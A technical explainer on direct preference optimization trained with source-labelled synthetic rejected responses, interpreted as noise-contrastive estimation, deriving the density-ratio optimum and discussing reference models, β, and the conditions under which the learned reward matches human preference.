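# Preference optimization with synthetic rejected responses as noise-contrastive estimation

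## Preference pairs, direct preference optimization and noise-contrastive estimation

Preference optimization is a stage of large language model training in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Training raises the probability of the chosen response in each pair relative to that of the rejected response. This stage usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. In the original form of the method, human annotators read both responses in a pair and picked the better one.

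Human annotation is slow and expensive, so many datasets now contain pairs that nobody compared. The developer pairs a response expected to be good with one expected to be worse. The second response might come from a weaker model or an earlier version of the model in training (as in self-play fine-tuning), or it might be a good answer with errors added deliberately. A synthetic rejected response is one labeled as rejected because of how it was produced, without anyone comparing it with the other response.

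Training on such pairs closely resembles an older statistical technique, noise-contrastive estimation (NCE). In NCE, a classifier learns to tell real data from artificial noise, and the trained classifier contains an estimate of the distribution that produced the data. The two ideas developed in separate literatures and are easier to understand separately first.

### Comparisons and rewards

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" One response is "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." Another has a paragraph about egg sizes and altitude before the answer of six or seven minutes. Most annotators might pick the short answer, but some won't, and the same person might choose differently on another day. A model of such data therefore has to predict how often annotators prefer one response to the other.

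The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who wrote of "playing strengths", and to Bradley and Terry's version of 1952. Each competitor i has a positive strength γ_i, and i beats j with probability γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). Write r for the logarithm of the strength, and the rule for two responses a and b becomes

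P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

In language-model work, r is called the reward. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. The comparisons can therefore rank the egg answers, but they can't show whether a good egg answer is better than a good answer about tax law.

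The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that all the responses fit on a single scale. Annotators violate this assumption if they prefer a to b for its brevity, b to c for its accuracy and c to a for its tone. Fang and colleagues describe the restriction in terms of free parameters. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities among n objects, but the model has only n − 1 free parameters to reproduce them. For ten responses, that means nine parameters for 45 probabilities.

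A reward model is a neural network that maps a prompt x and a response y to a number r(x, y). Training fits the network by logistic regression on reward differences, minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) averaged over the dataset, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one.

### From a reward to a tuned model

A fitted reward still has to change the language model somehow. Simply making the model produce whatever scores highest works badly. The reward is accurate only near the responses it came from, and a model that chases it without restraint can collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen starting point, the reference model π_ref:

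maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from the model π.

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π / π_ref) over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The parameter β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average, and for each prompt the objective becomes −β KL(π ‖ π_r) + β log Z(x), where

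π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The term with Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence can't go below zero, so the best π is π_r itself. In words: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and rescale. Suppose the reference model gives two egg answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1 the solution makes the better one 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

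The trouble is Z(x), a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Earlier methods avoided it by running reinforcement learning against the fitted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter way, which consists of reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

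Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains no separate reward at all, only the probabilities of two language models. With the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π_r, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one pair is

−log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

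The quantity β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward. Computing the loss for a pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model. When training starts from the reference model, both implicit rewards are initially zero, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair.

Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with a weight of β σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The weight is near β for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly and near zero for pairs that it already orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the model degenerate.

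Writing the reward in this form loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same tuned model. Under mild conditions, every reward has an equivalent in the form of an implicit reward. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* that in practice training often stops short of the optimum, because models have limited capacity and optimization is imperfect.

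The derivation requires labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula for *some* r, but r doesn't have to describe anyone's taste. This matters a great deal for synthetic pairs. Rafailov and colleagues had human judgments in mind, but if the labels come from another process, the same loss will fit that process's r.

### Learning a distribution by classification

NCE was developed for a different problem: fitting models that give every possible observation a positive score but don't guarantee that the scores sum to one. Turning the scores into probabilities means dividing by their total, which nobody can compute for images or sentences. Maximum likelihood can't estimate the total as an extra parameter either, because the likelihood grows without limit as the estimated total shrinks toward zero. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) proposed avoiding this problem by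 using logistic regression to distinguish observed data from artificially generated noise.

Here is how it works. Take the data, which come from an unknown density p_d, and add an equal number of samples from a noise density p_n that you chose yourself and can compute. Shuffle them together and pick up one item u. By Bayes' rule the probability that u is data is

p_d(u) / (p_d(u) + p_n(u)) = σ( log [p_d(u) / p_n(u)] ).

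A logistic classifier outputs σ(G(u)) for some score G, so the score that best predicts the labels is the log density ratio, log(p_d / p_n). Since p_n is known, adding log p_n to the score gives log p_d. For example, if the classifier gives odds of three to one that an item is data, and the noise density there is 0.02, the data density is 0.06. If there are ν noise samples for every data point, the same argument holds with νp_n in place of p_n.

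Noise-contrastive estimation uses the model being fitted as part of the classifier, rather than training a separate network. The classifier's score is log p_m(u) − log p_n(u), where p_m is the model and p_n is the noise distribution, so training the classifier also fits the model. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) proves that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the objective has its maximum where p_m equals the data distribution p_d. The fitted model therefore sums to one, although training does not constrain it to.

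The proof that there is no other solution requires the noise to have positive density wherever the data do. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give the example of data on the positive half of the number line and noise on the negative half. A classifier separates these perfectly by sign and learns nothing about how the data are distributed among the positive numbers. Likewise, if a noise source never produces one-sentence answers, every one-sentence answer in the heap is data, and the classifier cannot learn which of them are common and which are rare.

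Even short of that extreme, noise can be too easy to tell from the data. Gutmann and Hyvärinen advise choosing noise that resembles the data in some respect, because a classifier can reject very different noise without learning much about the data's structure. They also find that if the noise has exactly the data's distribution and the model is normalized, using one noise sample per data point gives twice the squared error of maximum likelihood in large samples, and using ten gives 1.1 times. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, describe classifiers that discriminate almost perfectly but still estimate the density ratio badly. This happens, for example, when the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeds some tens of nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). Long texts can reach this level with small differences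 per token, since an average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over a 300-token response.

### Picking the true sample out of several

The classifier so far looks at one item at a time. In the ranking form of NCE it sees several at once, one true sample and K noise samples, and has to say which is the true one. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, use a loss of this type, which they named InfoNCE, and their derivation takes two lines. If item i is the true one, the probability of the whole set is p_d(y_i) times the noise probabilities of all the others. Divide by the noise probability of every item, and the chance that i is the true one becomes

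[p_d(y_i)/p_n(y_i)] / Σ_j [p_d(y_j)/p_n(y_j)].

So the best score is again the log density ratio, up to a constant, and this holds for any number of noise samples.

With K = 1 there are two items, and the formula reduces to σ(s(y_0) − s(y_1)), where s is the log density ratio. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the log density ratio in place of the reward.

Suppose the data source produces the short egg answer with probability 0.03 and the long one with probability 0.01, while the noise source produces them with probabilities 0.01 and 0.04. If one answer is drawn from each source, the probability that the short one comes from the data and the long one from the noise is 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0012. The probability of the reverse is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Given a pair made up of these two answers, the short one is therefore the data sample with probability 12/13. The ratio of data density to noise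 density is 3 for the short answer and 1/4 for the long one, and σ(log 3 − log(1/4)) is also 12/13.

Once there are prompts, the binary form of NCE needs a more flexible score function than the ranking form. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) studies models that give a distribution over y for each input x, so each input has its own total Z(x). For any K ≥ 1, the binary form finds the right distribution if the score function is flexible enough to absorb log Z(x) for every input, and it can fail otherwise. The ranking form doesn't need this flexibility because it compares candidates for the same input, so Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. It therefore determines the scores only up to an unknown constant for each prompt.

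### The rejected response as noise

DPO is a ranking NCE loss with a particular score. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He et al., 2024) sets up a classification task in which one of K responses comes from an ideal tuned model and the others come from the pretrained model. With two responses, and in the limit where only the higher-rated one counts, the loss for this task is the DPO loss. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu et al., 2025) derives the same formula from ranking NCE, using the rejected response as the single noise sample.

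The noise-contrastive reading is somewhat strained for pairs that people judged. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outline, both responses come from the reference model, and a person then marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. One has to imagine that the chosen response came from an ideal model that nobody has. With synthetic rejected responses, the reading becomes literal, because the developer drew the two responses from different sources and the label records which source each came from.

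Here p+(y|x) is the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt x, and p−(y|x) is the distribution of rejected ones. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that if, for each prompt, one draws the two members of the pair independently from p+ and p−, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with log(p+/p−) as the reward. They add that a developer can arrange this by using one "good" generator and one "bad" one. With independent draws, labels assigned by source therefore always fit on one scale, whether or not human preferences do.

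In a judged pair of answers to the egg question, an annotator has read both and preferred the short one, so the label is noisy evidence that the short one is better. Now suppose the developer takes the short answer from a collection of human-written replies and pairs it with a sample from last month's version of the model, and the sample reads "Six minutes, then cool it under the tap." A cook would call the two equally good, but the dataset lists the sample as rejected because the model wrote it. More careful annotation would not change this, because no annotator compared the answers and the label correctly records their origin. A model trained on such labels can learn which phrasings, lengths, facts and habits are more common in one source than in the other, but it can learn about quality only if the sources differ in quality.

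Many real datasets fall between the two cases. *DCRM* (2025) sorts common recipes by where the responses come from and by what assigns the preference. Some recipes take both responses from one model and label them with a reward model, some take them from different models and use a judge model, and some always prefer the response from the "stronger" model. Only the last kind yields synthetic rejected responses, because in the other two a model compares the responses.

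The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a judge to build preference pairs for a family of Japanese models. The developers sampled four responses per prompt from the model itself and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, score them. They took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. For helpfulness data, they kept a pair only if the best score exceeded 6 and the two scores differed by at least 2 points, and they dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

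Picking the winner and loser from one batch makes the two draws dependent, because the loser must come from the batch that the winner beat. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula generally fails to hold exactly in this case. The better of two texts wins whenever the two are compared, so an unbounded reward function can always lower the loss further by widening the gap between their rewards. For bounded reward functions, the result approaches that of independent draws as the batch grows.

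*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) has both source and quality labels for the same texts. For each prompt, it samples two responses under an instruction to be extremely detailed and comprehensive and two under the plain instruction, and labels the two groups positive and negative "by construction". A judge model also scores all four. The paper concludes that a label assigned by construction "is thus not a quality label", and it builds its pairs from the judge's scores, requiring a difference of at least one point. This is one project in one language, with a model as the judge, so it can't show how often source labels disagree with quality. It does show that, in this project, a plausible guess about which prompt yields the better answer was not good enough for building preference pairs.

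There are good cost reasons to train on source-labelled pairs, but the labels record only where each response came from, so anyone who uses them needs to know what the model converges to. The answer depends on β and three distributions, p+, p− and π_ref, because the frozen model in the DPO loss need not be the source of the rejected responses. A second question is how p− shapes the result. For example, if good answers about cooking an egg are paired with rambling ones, the model learns to be brief, whereas if they are paired with answers that give the wrong cooking time, it learns the correct time. The hardest question is when the learned reward departs from what people prefer, because the training loss doesn't reveal this. The loss falls just as well when the only difference between the two sources is that one begins its responses with "Great question!"

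## What the model converges to when rejected responses are manufactured

When a developer labels pairs by source, simple algebra gives the point at which DPO training ends up, at least in the ideal case of unlimited data and a model that can fit anything. The trained model converges to

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [p+(y|x) / p−(y|x)]^(1/β),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". The fraction in brackets is the density ratio of the two sources. Training takes the reference model and multiplies the probability of each response by a power of this ratio. With β = 0.1 that power is ten, so the result can look quite unlike either source.

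### Deriving the optimum

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The developer draws a chosen response from p+ and, independently, a rejected response from p−. Write ρ for the density ratio p+/p−. By the argument given earlier for ranking NCE, the chance that a is the chosen one in a pair of texts a and b is

p+(a)p−(b) / [p+(a)p−(b) + p+(b)p−(a)] = σ(log ρ(a) − log ρ(b)).

Bradley-Terry thus holds as an identity, with log ρ as the reward, whichever two sources the developer picks.

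The next step is to find the model that minimizes the DPO loss on such labels. Let s(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] be the implicit reward. Out of an unlimited supply of pairs, collect all those that consist of the same two texts a and b. In a share q of them a is the chosen response, where q is the chance just computed. The average loss in this group is

−q log σ(s(a) − s(b)) − (1 − q) log σ(s(b) − s(a)),

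and it is smallest when σ(s(a) − s(b)) = q. Since q equals σ(log ρ(a) − log ρ(b)), the loss is at its minimum when s(a) − s(b) = log ρ(a) − log ρ(b). A single function meets this condition for every pair of texts at once, namely s(y) = log ρ(y) + c, where c is the same for all responses to the prompt. Putting back the definition of s gives

β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = log ρ(y) + c,

and solving for π gives the formula at the start of the section. The constant c takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one.

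In the egg example from the previous section, the density ratio was 3 for the short answer and 1/4 for the long one, so they differ by a factor of 12. The chosen source produces the short answer only three times as often as the long one. But suppose the reference model gives both answers the same probability. The trained model then makes the short answer 12 times as likely as the long one with β = 1, 144 times as likely with β = 0.5, and about 62 billion times as likely with β = 0.1.

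Apart from the constant, the ideal implicit reward is log ρ for every value of β, so changing β only changes how far the model's probabilities have to move to give responses the same relative scores.

The lowest possible loss isn't zero either. When the short and long egg answers are paired, the long one is chosen in one pair out of thirteen, so the average loss on these pairs can't fall below about 0.27. If the two sources are identical, the minimum is log 2, which is the loss at the start of training. The minimum approaches zero as the sources become easier to tell apart.

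### Three choices of reference model

On a logarithmic scale the result is a sum:

log π = log π_ref + (1/β)(log p+ − log p−) + constant.

The model converges to the reference model shifted in the direction of the difference between the two sources, and 1/β sets the size of the shift. The table shows an imaginary case with only three possible answers to the egg question: the time alone, the time with a one-sentence reason, and a long paragraph. Both sources give the time alone in half of their answers, but the chosen source gives the time with a reason more often than the rejected source does, and the long paragraph less often.

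| Answer | p− | p+ | ρ | π_ref = p−, β = 1 | π_ref = p−, β = 0.1 | π_ref = p+, β = 1 | π_ref = p+, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Time and reason | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Long paragraph | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | under 0.001 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |

If the rejected responses come from the reference model, then p− = π_ref, and with β = 1 the two cancel, leaving p+. The trained model therefore reproduces the chosen source exactly. Self-play fine-tuning has this structure. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) take the prompts of a supervised fine-tuning dataset, have the current model answer them, and use a logistic loss to train the next version to tell those answers from the human-written ones. They prove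 that the objective reaches its global optimum only when the model matches the data distribution. This is consistent with the formula, because when p+ and p− are the same, the density ratio is 1 everywhere and the reference model is already optimal for any β.

A single round with another β ends somewhere else, though. With p− = π_ref and β = 0.1 the formula becomes

π ∝ p+^10 / π_ref^9.

The model moves from the reference in the direction of the chosen source and ends up ten times as far from the reference as the chosen source is. In the table, the answer with a reason ends up with 91% of the probability, although the chosen source gives it only 40% of the time. The bare time drops from 0.50 to 0.09. It is the most common chosen response, but it is equally common among the rejected ones, so its ratio is 1, and an answer with a ratio of 1.33 overtakes it once both ratios are raised to the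 tenth power. A small β therefore concentrates the model on responses that the chosen source produces *more often than the rejected source does*, rather than on those the chosen source produces most often. With a β above 1, the model stops short of p+. With β = 2, it converges to the rescaled geometric mean of π_ref and p+.

In practice, β is usually small. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, train language models with β between 0.02 and 0.2, so the exponent on the density ratio lies between 5 and 50.

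Many developers first fine-tune the model on the chosen responses and then use it as the reference, so π_ref is already close to p+. With β = 1 the formula then gives p+²/p−, which moves the model past the chosen source, away from the rejected one. The long paragraph, which the chosen source writes 10% of the time, falls to 5%. Starting from p+ is the same as starting from p− with the exponent on p+/p− increased by one, so p+ with β = 1 leads to the same model as p− with β = 0.5. This extrapolation can produce a model better than anything in the dataset if the sources differ in quality, but it exaggerates any quirk that distinguishes the chosen source from the rejected one.

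The reference model can also be unrelated to the models that produced the pairs, as when a developer downloads pairs that someone else made from a strong and a weak model. Training still pushes the new model in the direction from the weak source to the strong one, even if it is already past the strong one. Suppose the new model writes the long paragraph only 2% of the time, less often than the chosen source does. With β = 1, training will still halve the odds of the long paragraph against the bare time, because the ratio of chosen to rejected probability is half as large for the paragraph as for the bare time.

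The case p− = π_ref holds only if the developer samples rejected responses from the reference model at temperature 1 and doesn't cut off unlikely tokens. This is because π_ref in the loss is the model's own probability for a text, whereas p− is the distribution of the sampler's outputs. At a lower temperature, the rejected responses contain too many of the model's typical answers. This lowers the density ratio for those answers, so training makes them less likely even if the chosen source produces them just as often as the reference model does.

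### Why the sampling distribution drops out with human labels

Now suppose the developer draws both responses from one distribution μ, and an annotator picks the better one. Texts a and b are paired with a frequency proportional to μ(a)μ(b), but the share of those pairs in which a wins depends only on the annotators. If they follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r, this share is σ(r(a) − r(b)). The best implicit reward matches it however often the pair appears, so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β) and doesn't depend on μ.

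A result by Kim and colleagues puts both kinds of data into one formula. They show that the optimal DPO model satisfies

π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × (odds that a is the chosen one)^(1/β).

The model that training converges to depends only on the reference model and the odds that response a is labeled as preferred to response b. These odds reflect people's preferences when people label the responses, but when responses are labeled according to their source, the odds equal ρ(a)/ρ(b) and so depend on both sampling distributions.

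Suppose annotators prefer the short egg answer to the long one 73% of the time, which is odds of 2.7:1. If the developer switches to a generator that writes short answers three times as often, more comparisons will include short answers, but the short answer will still win 73% of its comparisons with the long one. With source labels, the same switch changes the target. In the earlier example, the rejected source wrote the short answer with probability 0.01. Raising that to 0.03, while people's opinions and everything else stay the same, lowers the odds in favor of the short answer from 12:1 to 4:1.

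The independence from μ relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which is why Chen, He and colleagues (2026) call it "fragile" in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. If annotators' preferences form a cycle, no implicit reward fits every group of pairs. The best compromise gives more weight to the larger groups, and their sizes depend on μ. Most of the paper's analysis concerns identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. For any number of responses above two, there are preferences with a clear ranking for which IPO can put the best response in any position except the last, depending on μ. If the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, IPO always ranks the responses correctly, but the distances between them still depend on μ.

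The density-ratio formula doesn't apply to a judged dataset with the chosen half as p+ and the rejected half as p−, because the two responses in a judged pair aren't independent. Suppose a generator produces two responses equally often, and their reward gap is 3, so the better one wins 95% of the time when the two are compared. Half of the pairs contain the same response twice, and these pairs add equally to both halves of the dataset. The better response therefore makes up 73% of the chosen half and 27% of the rejected half, so its density ratio is about 7 times the other response's. But DPO learns odds of 20 from the actual pairs. It would learn odds of about 7 if a developer shuffled the dataset, pairing each chosen response with a random rejected response to the same prompt. Shuffling discards the human comparisons and keeps only the label for which half each response came from.

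### What the noise-contrastive reading estimates

The link to NCE comes with a claim about what training estimates. Chen, Liu and colleagues start from the aim of fitting a distribution by maximum likelihood to responses from π*, the ideal tuned model. The distribution they fit is

p_θ(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(β r_θ(x, y)) / Z_θ(x), with r_θ = log(π_θ/π_ref),

where μ is now the source of the noise samples. They use ranking NCE to approximate Z_θ with one response y_0 from π* and M samples from μ, which leads to the loss

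−β r_θ(x, y_0) + log Σ_i exp(β r_θ(x, y_i)), with i running from 0 to M.

With M = 1, this is exactly the DPO loss. On this view, the purpose of rejected responses is to help estimate a normalizing constant.

Their proof treats p_θ as an estimate of π*, and in the ideal case it is a correct one. But p_θ isn't the language model. The model that will answer users is π_θ. Setting p_θ equal to π* in their equation gives μ(π_θ/π_ref)^β ∝ π*, and solving for the language model gives

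π_θ ∝ π_ref (π*/μ)^(1/β).

This is the formula derived above, with π* as p+ and μ as p−. The classifier inside the loss can be perfect while the language model is far from π*. In the table's column for π_ref = p− and β = 0.1, p_θ equals p+ to the last decimal place, but the language model gives one answer 91% of the time.

The language model arrives at p+ only if

p− ∝ p+^(1−β) · π_ref^β.

With β = 1, this means that the rejected responses come from the reference model, as in the first round of self-play. With β = 0.1, the rejected source must lie nine tenths of the way from the reference model to the chosen source on a logarithmic scale, and few developers build such a source on purpose.

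Chen and colleagues published their paper at the AAAI conference in March 2026 with a new subtitle, *Your Policy Is Secretly an NLL Estimator*. The policy is the language model, and NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. Strictly, the estimator is p_θ, which combines the policy with μ, π_ref and β. They show that the gradient of the estimated normalizing constant is unbiased when y_0 comes from p_θ, and they take this as a reason to draw chosen responses from the current model. But responses drawn from the current model are samples from p_θ only if the two distributions are the same, which is true throughout training if μ = π_ref and β = 1.

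The ranking loss has the same ideal optimum for any number of noise samples, so adding more rejected responses from the same source shouldn't move the target. One of the paper's experiments fits this. The researchers trained a Llama-3.1-8B model with one, two and three randomly picked rejected responses per prompt, and its win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark were 33.7%, 33.7% and 34.4%. The evidence is weak, because many different targets could produce similar win rates, and because the pairs came from ranked lists of responses. (The algorithm that the paper proposes favors rejected responses that the current model scores highly, so there p− changes during training and no fixed formula applies.)

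### Working backwards from a target

A developer may prefer to ask the reverse question: given the model I want, what should the rejected responses be? Call the target π* and solve the optimum formula for p−:

p− ∝ p+ (π_ref/π*)^β.

Won and colleagues prove the most common case, in which the chosen responses come from the reference model. The ideal rejected distribution is then

p− ∝ π_ref (π_ref/π*)^β,

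and they show that no other rejected distribution leads DPO to π*. Responses that the target should produce more often have to be rarer among the rejected responses than in the reference model, and vice versa.

The size of the difference depends on β. Suppose the target makes one response twice as likely, relative to another, as the reference does. With β = 1, the rejected source should produce the first response half as often relative to the second. With β = 0.1, it should produce it 0.93 times as often, which would be hard to detect in a few hundred samples. Conversely, a rejected source that visibly differs from the reference model, combined with β = 0.1, implies an extreme target. People who choose a conspicuously bad rejected source and a small β probably don't intend such a large change.

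This result rests on a theorem by Won and colleagues. They call the rescaled ratio of two models the *differential information distribution*, since it describes what one model would have to learn to become the other. If the step from the rejected source to the reference matches the step from the reference to the target π*, up to the power β, then the labels contain the information needed to reach π*. They prove that under this condition β log(π/π_ref), plus a constant, is the only reward for which preference training recovers π*.

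One alternative is to leave out the reference model and use β log π as the reward. By the same derivation, the optimum is then proportional to ρ^(1/β), without the factor π_ref. A density ratio alone makes a poor language model. A string of random characters may be about equally improbable under both sources, which gives it a ratio near 1, the same as a good answer that has similarly high probability under both. The factor π_ref keeps the random string improbable. Won and colleagues compared the two rewards by training Mistral-7B on two instruction-following datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, and scoring the outputs with a separate reward model. The version with the reference model scored higher on both. The labels in those datasets reflect quality ratings, so the experiment supports keeping the reference model in the loss but doesn't test the formula for source-labelled pairs.

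Their direct test replaces the language model with a list of 32 options, each with its own adjustable score. They draw the reference scores θ_ref at random and set the target scores to θ* = θ_ref/τ, so the target is more even than the reference when τ is above 1 and more peaked when τ is below 1. Chosen options come from the reference. Rejected options come from a distribution with scores θ_l = 2θ_ref − θ*, which is the ideal one for β = 1. With τ = 4, the rejected scores are 1.75 times the reference scores, so the model learns to spread out its choices by avoiding a more peaked version of the reference. DPO converged to the target and came closer to it than SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO, even though the researchers tuned the settings of those four losses to get as close as possible.

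This confirms the algebra. It has little bearing on language models, because a list of 32 independent scores can represent any density ratio, and the computer can draw as many pairs as it needs. Won and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from the ideal rejected distribution requires the target model, which nobody has before training. They suggest approximating it, for example with strong teacher models. The formula is more useful for checking a dataset than for building one, since a developer can use it to work out which target their existing rejected source implies.

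### What the derivation assumes

The derivation needs four things: independent draws, full support, unlimited data and a model that can fit any ratio.

Independence fails when the developer makes the rejected response by editing the chosen one. Let k(b|a) be the probability that editing a produces b. The chance that a is the original becomes

p+(a)k(b|a) / [p+(a)k(b|a) + p+(b)k(a|b)],

which in general doesn't have the Bradley-Terry form. It does if the edit is equally likely in both directions, as when a script swaps two randomly chosen words. Then k cancels, and the reward is log p+ instead of log(p+/p−). But the script only ever pairs texts that contain the same words, so the loss doesn't constrain the probability of one set of words against another. The optimum is no longer unique, and a model can reach it while moving most of its probability to texts that appear in no pair. Chen, Liu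 and colleagues tried a corruption of this type, in which they swapped two tokens of each chosen response. The Llama model trained on those pairs won 1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, against 24% for a model whose rejected responses came at random from a set that also included ordinary answers. They attribute the collapse to how little the texts in each pair differ. The missing constraint may have contributed.

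Full support means that both sources give some probability to every response the reference model can produce. If the chosen source sometimes writes a response that the rejected source never writes, its density ratio is infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses. If only the rejected source writes it, the ideal model gives it zero probability. If neither does, the ratio is undefined and the data don't determine the response's probability. For judged pairs, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly notes that when the dataset lacks responses with a high true reward, the optimal reward may not be identifiable in that region, and the loss contains no explicit signal to make such responses more likely. Softmax outputs give every text a positive probability, but a sampler that discards unlikely tokens sets many of those probabilities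 to zero.

The argument also assumed that every group of identical pairs is large enough to show its true odds. In a real dataset nearly every pair occurs only once, so the data don't show that the long egg answer is chosen in one pair out of thirteen. The model is trained on a single label for that pair and has to estimate the odds from similar texts.

Finally, the model has to be able to set each response's probability independently of the others, as a lookup table can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the exact correspondence between rewards and models holds for a lookup table, but that a real network can express only a subset of all rewards as implicit rewards. If log ρ lies outside that subset, training finds the closest fit within it, weighting frequent pairs more heavily than rare ones. The result then depends on the sampling distribution,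 even for human-labelled pairs that follow Bradley-Terry perfectly.

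## When the learned reward agrees with human preference

With source labels, the ideal implicit reward is log(p+/p−) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A developer can rely on this reward only if it orders responses the way people would. We assume for now that human utility can be written as a number u(x, y) that is higher for the response people prefer. When does log(p+/p−) rise and fall with u?

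### The tilt condition

It does if the two sources are identical except in how strongly they favor what people like. Let m(y|x) be some base distribution, and suppose that

p+ ∝ m · exp(a·u) and p− ∝ m · exp(b·u), with a > b.

Each source is then a "tilt" of the base: it multiplies the base probability of every response by an exponential of its utility, with strength a or b. Dividing one by the other cancels m and leaves

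log(p+/p−) = (a − b)u + constant.

So the learned reward is human utility multiplied by a − b. It agrees with human preference when a is greater than b, meaning that the source of the chosen responses favors utility more strongly than the source of the rejected ones. This holds even if both sources are excellent or both are poor. If a is smaller than b, the learned reward ranks responses in the opposite order from human preference.

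The cancellation of m is useful because a response's frequency is a poor guide to its quality. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its raw probabilities to simulate an annotator. The simulated annotator preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 in 97% of comparisons, because every extra token lowers a text's probability. This effect largely cancels in a ratio of two sources' probabilities, since both shrink with length.

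Pukdee and colleagues work with a special case in which the rejected source is the base, so that p+ = exp(r\*) · p− for some target reward r\*. In a simulation with 16 items, they tilted the rejected source by r\* with strengths from −16 to 16 and always tilted the chosen source by one unit more. The ideal reward was the same throughout, although the rejected items ranged from mostly the worst to mostly the best. With limited data, however, extreme strengths gave poor rankings. They also point out that designing sources this way requires knowing r\*, which training is supposed to find.

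If only the order of responses matters, log(p+/p−) must increase with u but need not be linear in it. Suppose a developer draws eight responses from a model, keeps the one people like best, and pairs it with a separate ninth sample. If F is the share of the model's responses that people like less than y, the density ratio is 8F⁷, which increases with u. But the learned reward distorts the distances between responses. Moving from the 10th percentile to the median adds 11.3 to the learned reward, while moving from the median to the 90th percentile adds only 4.1.

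Under the full tilt condition, lowering β is also safe in the ideal case. If the reference model is another tilt of m, with strength c, the trained model converges to a tilt with strength c + (a − b)/β, so a smaller β pushes it further in the direction people prefer. *DreOPD* (2026) makes this assumption explicitly for flow-matching models, which are used mainly to generate images, by setting the log-ratio between a teacher model and a reference equal to the true reward divided by β, minus a constant. Extrapolating further along this ratio then never lowers the average reward, because the average changes at a rate proportional to the reward's variance, which can't be negative. Without the assumption, the rate is proportional to the covariance between u and log(p+/p−), and the average reward falls when that covariance is negative.

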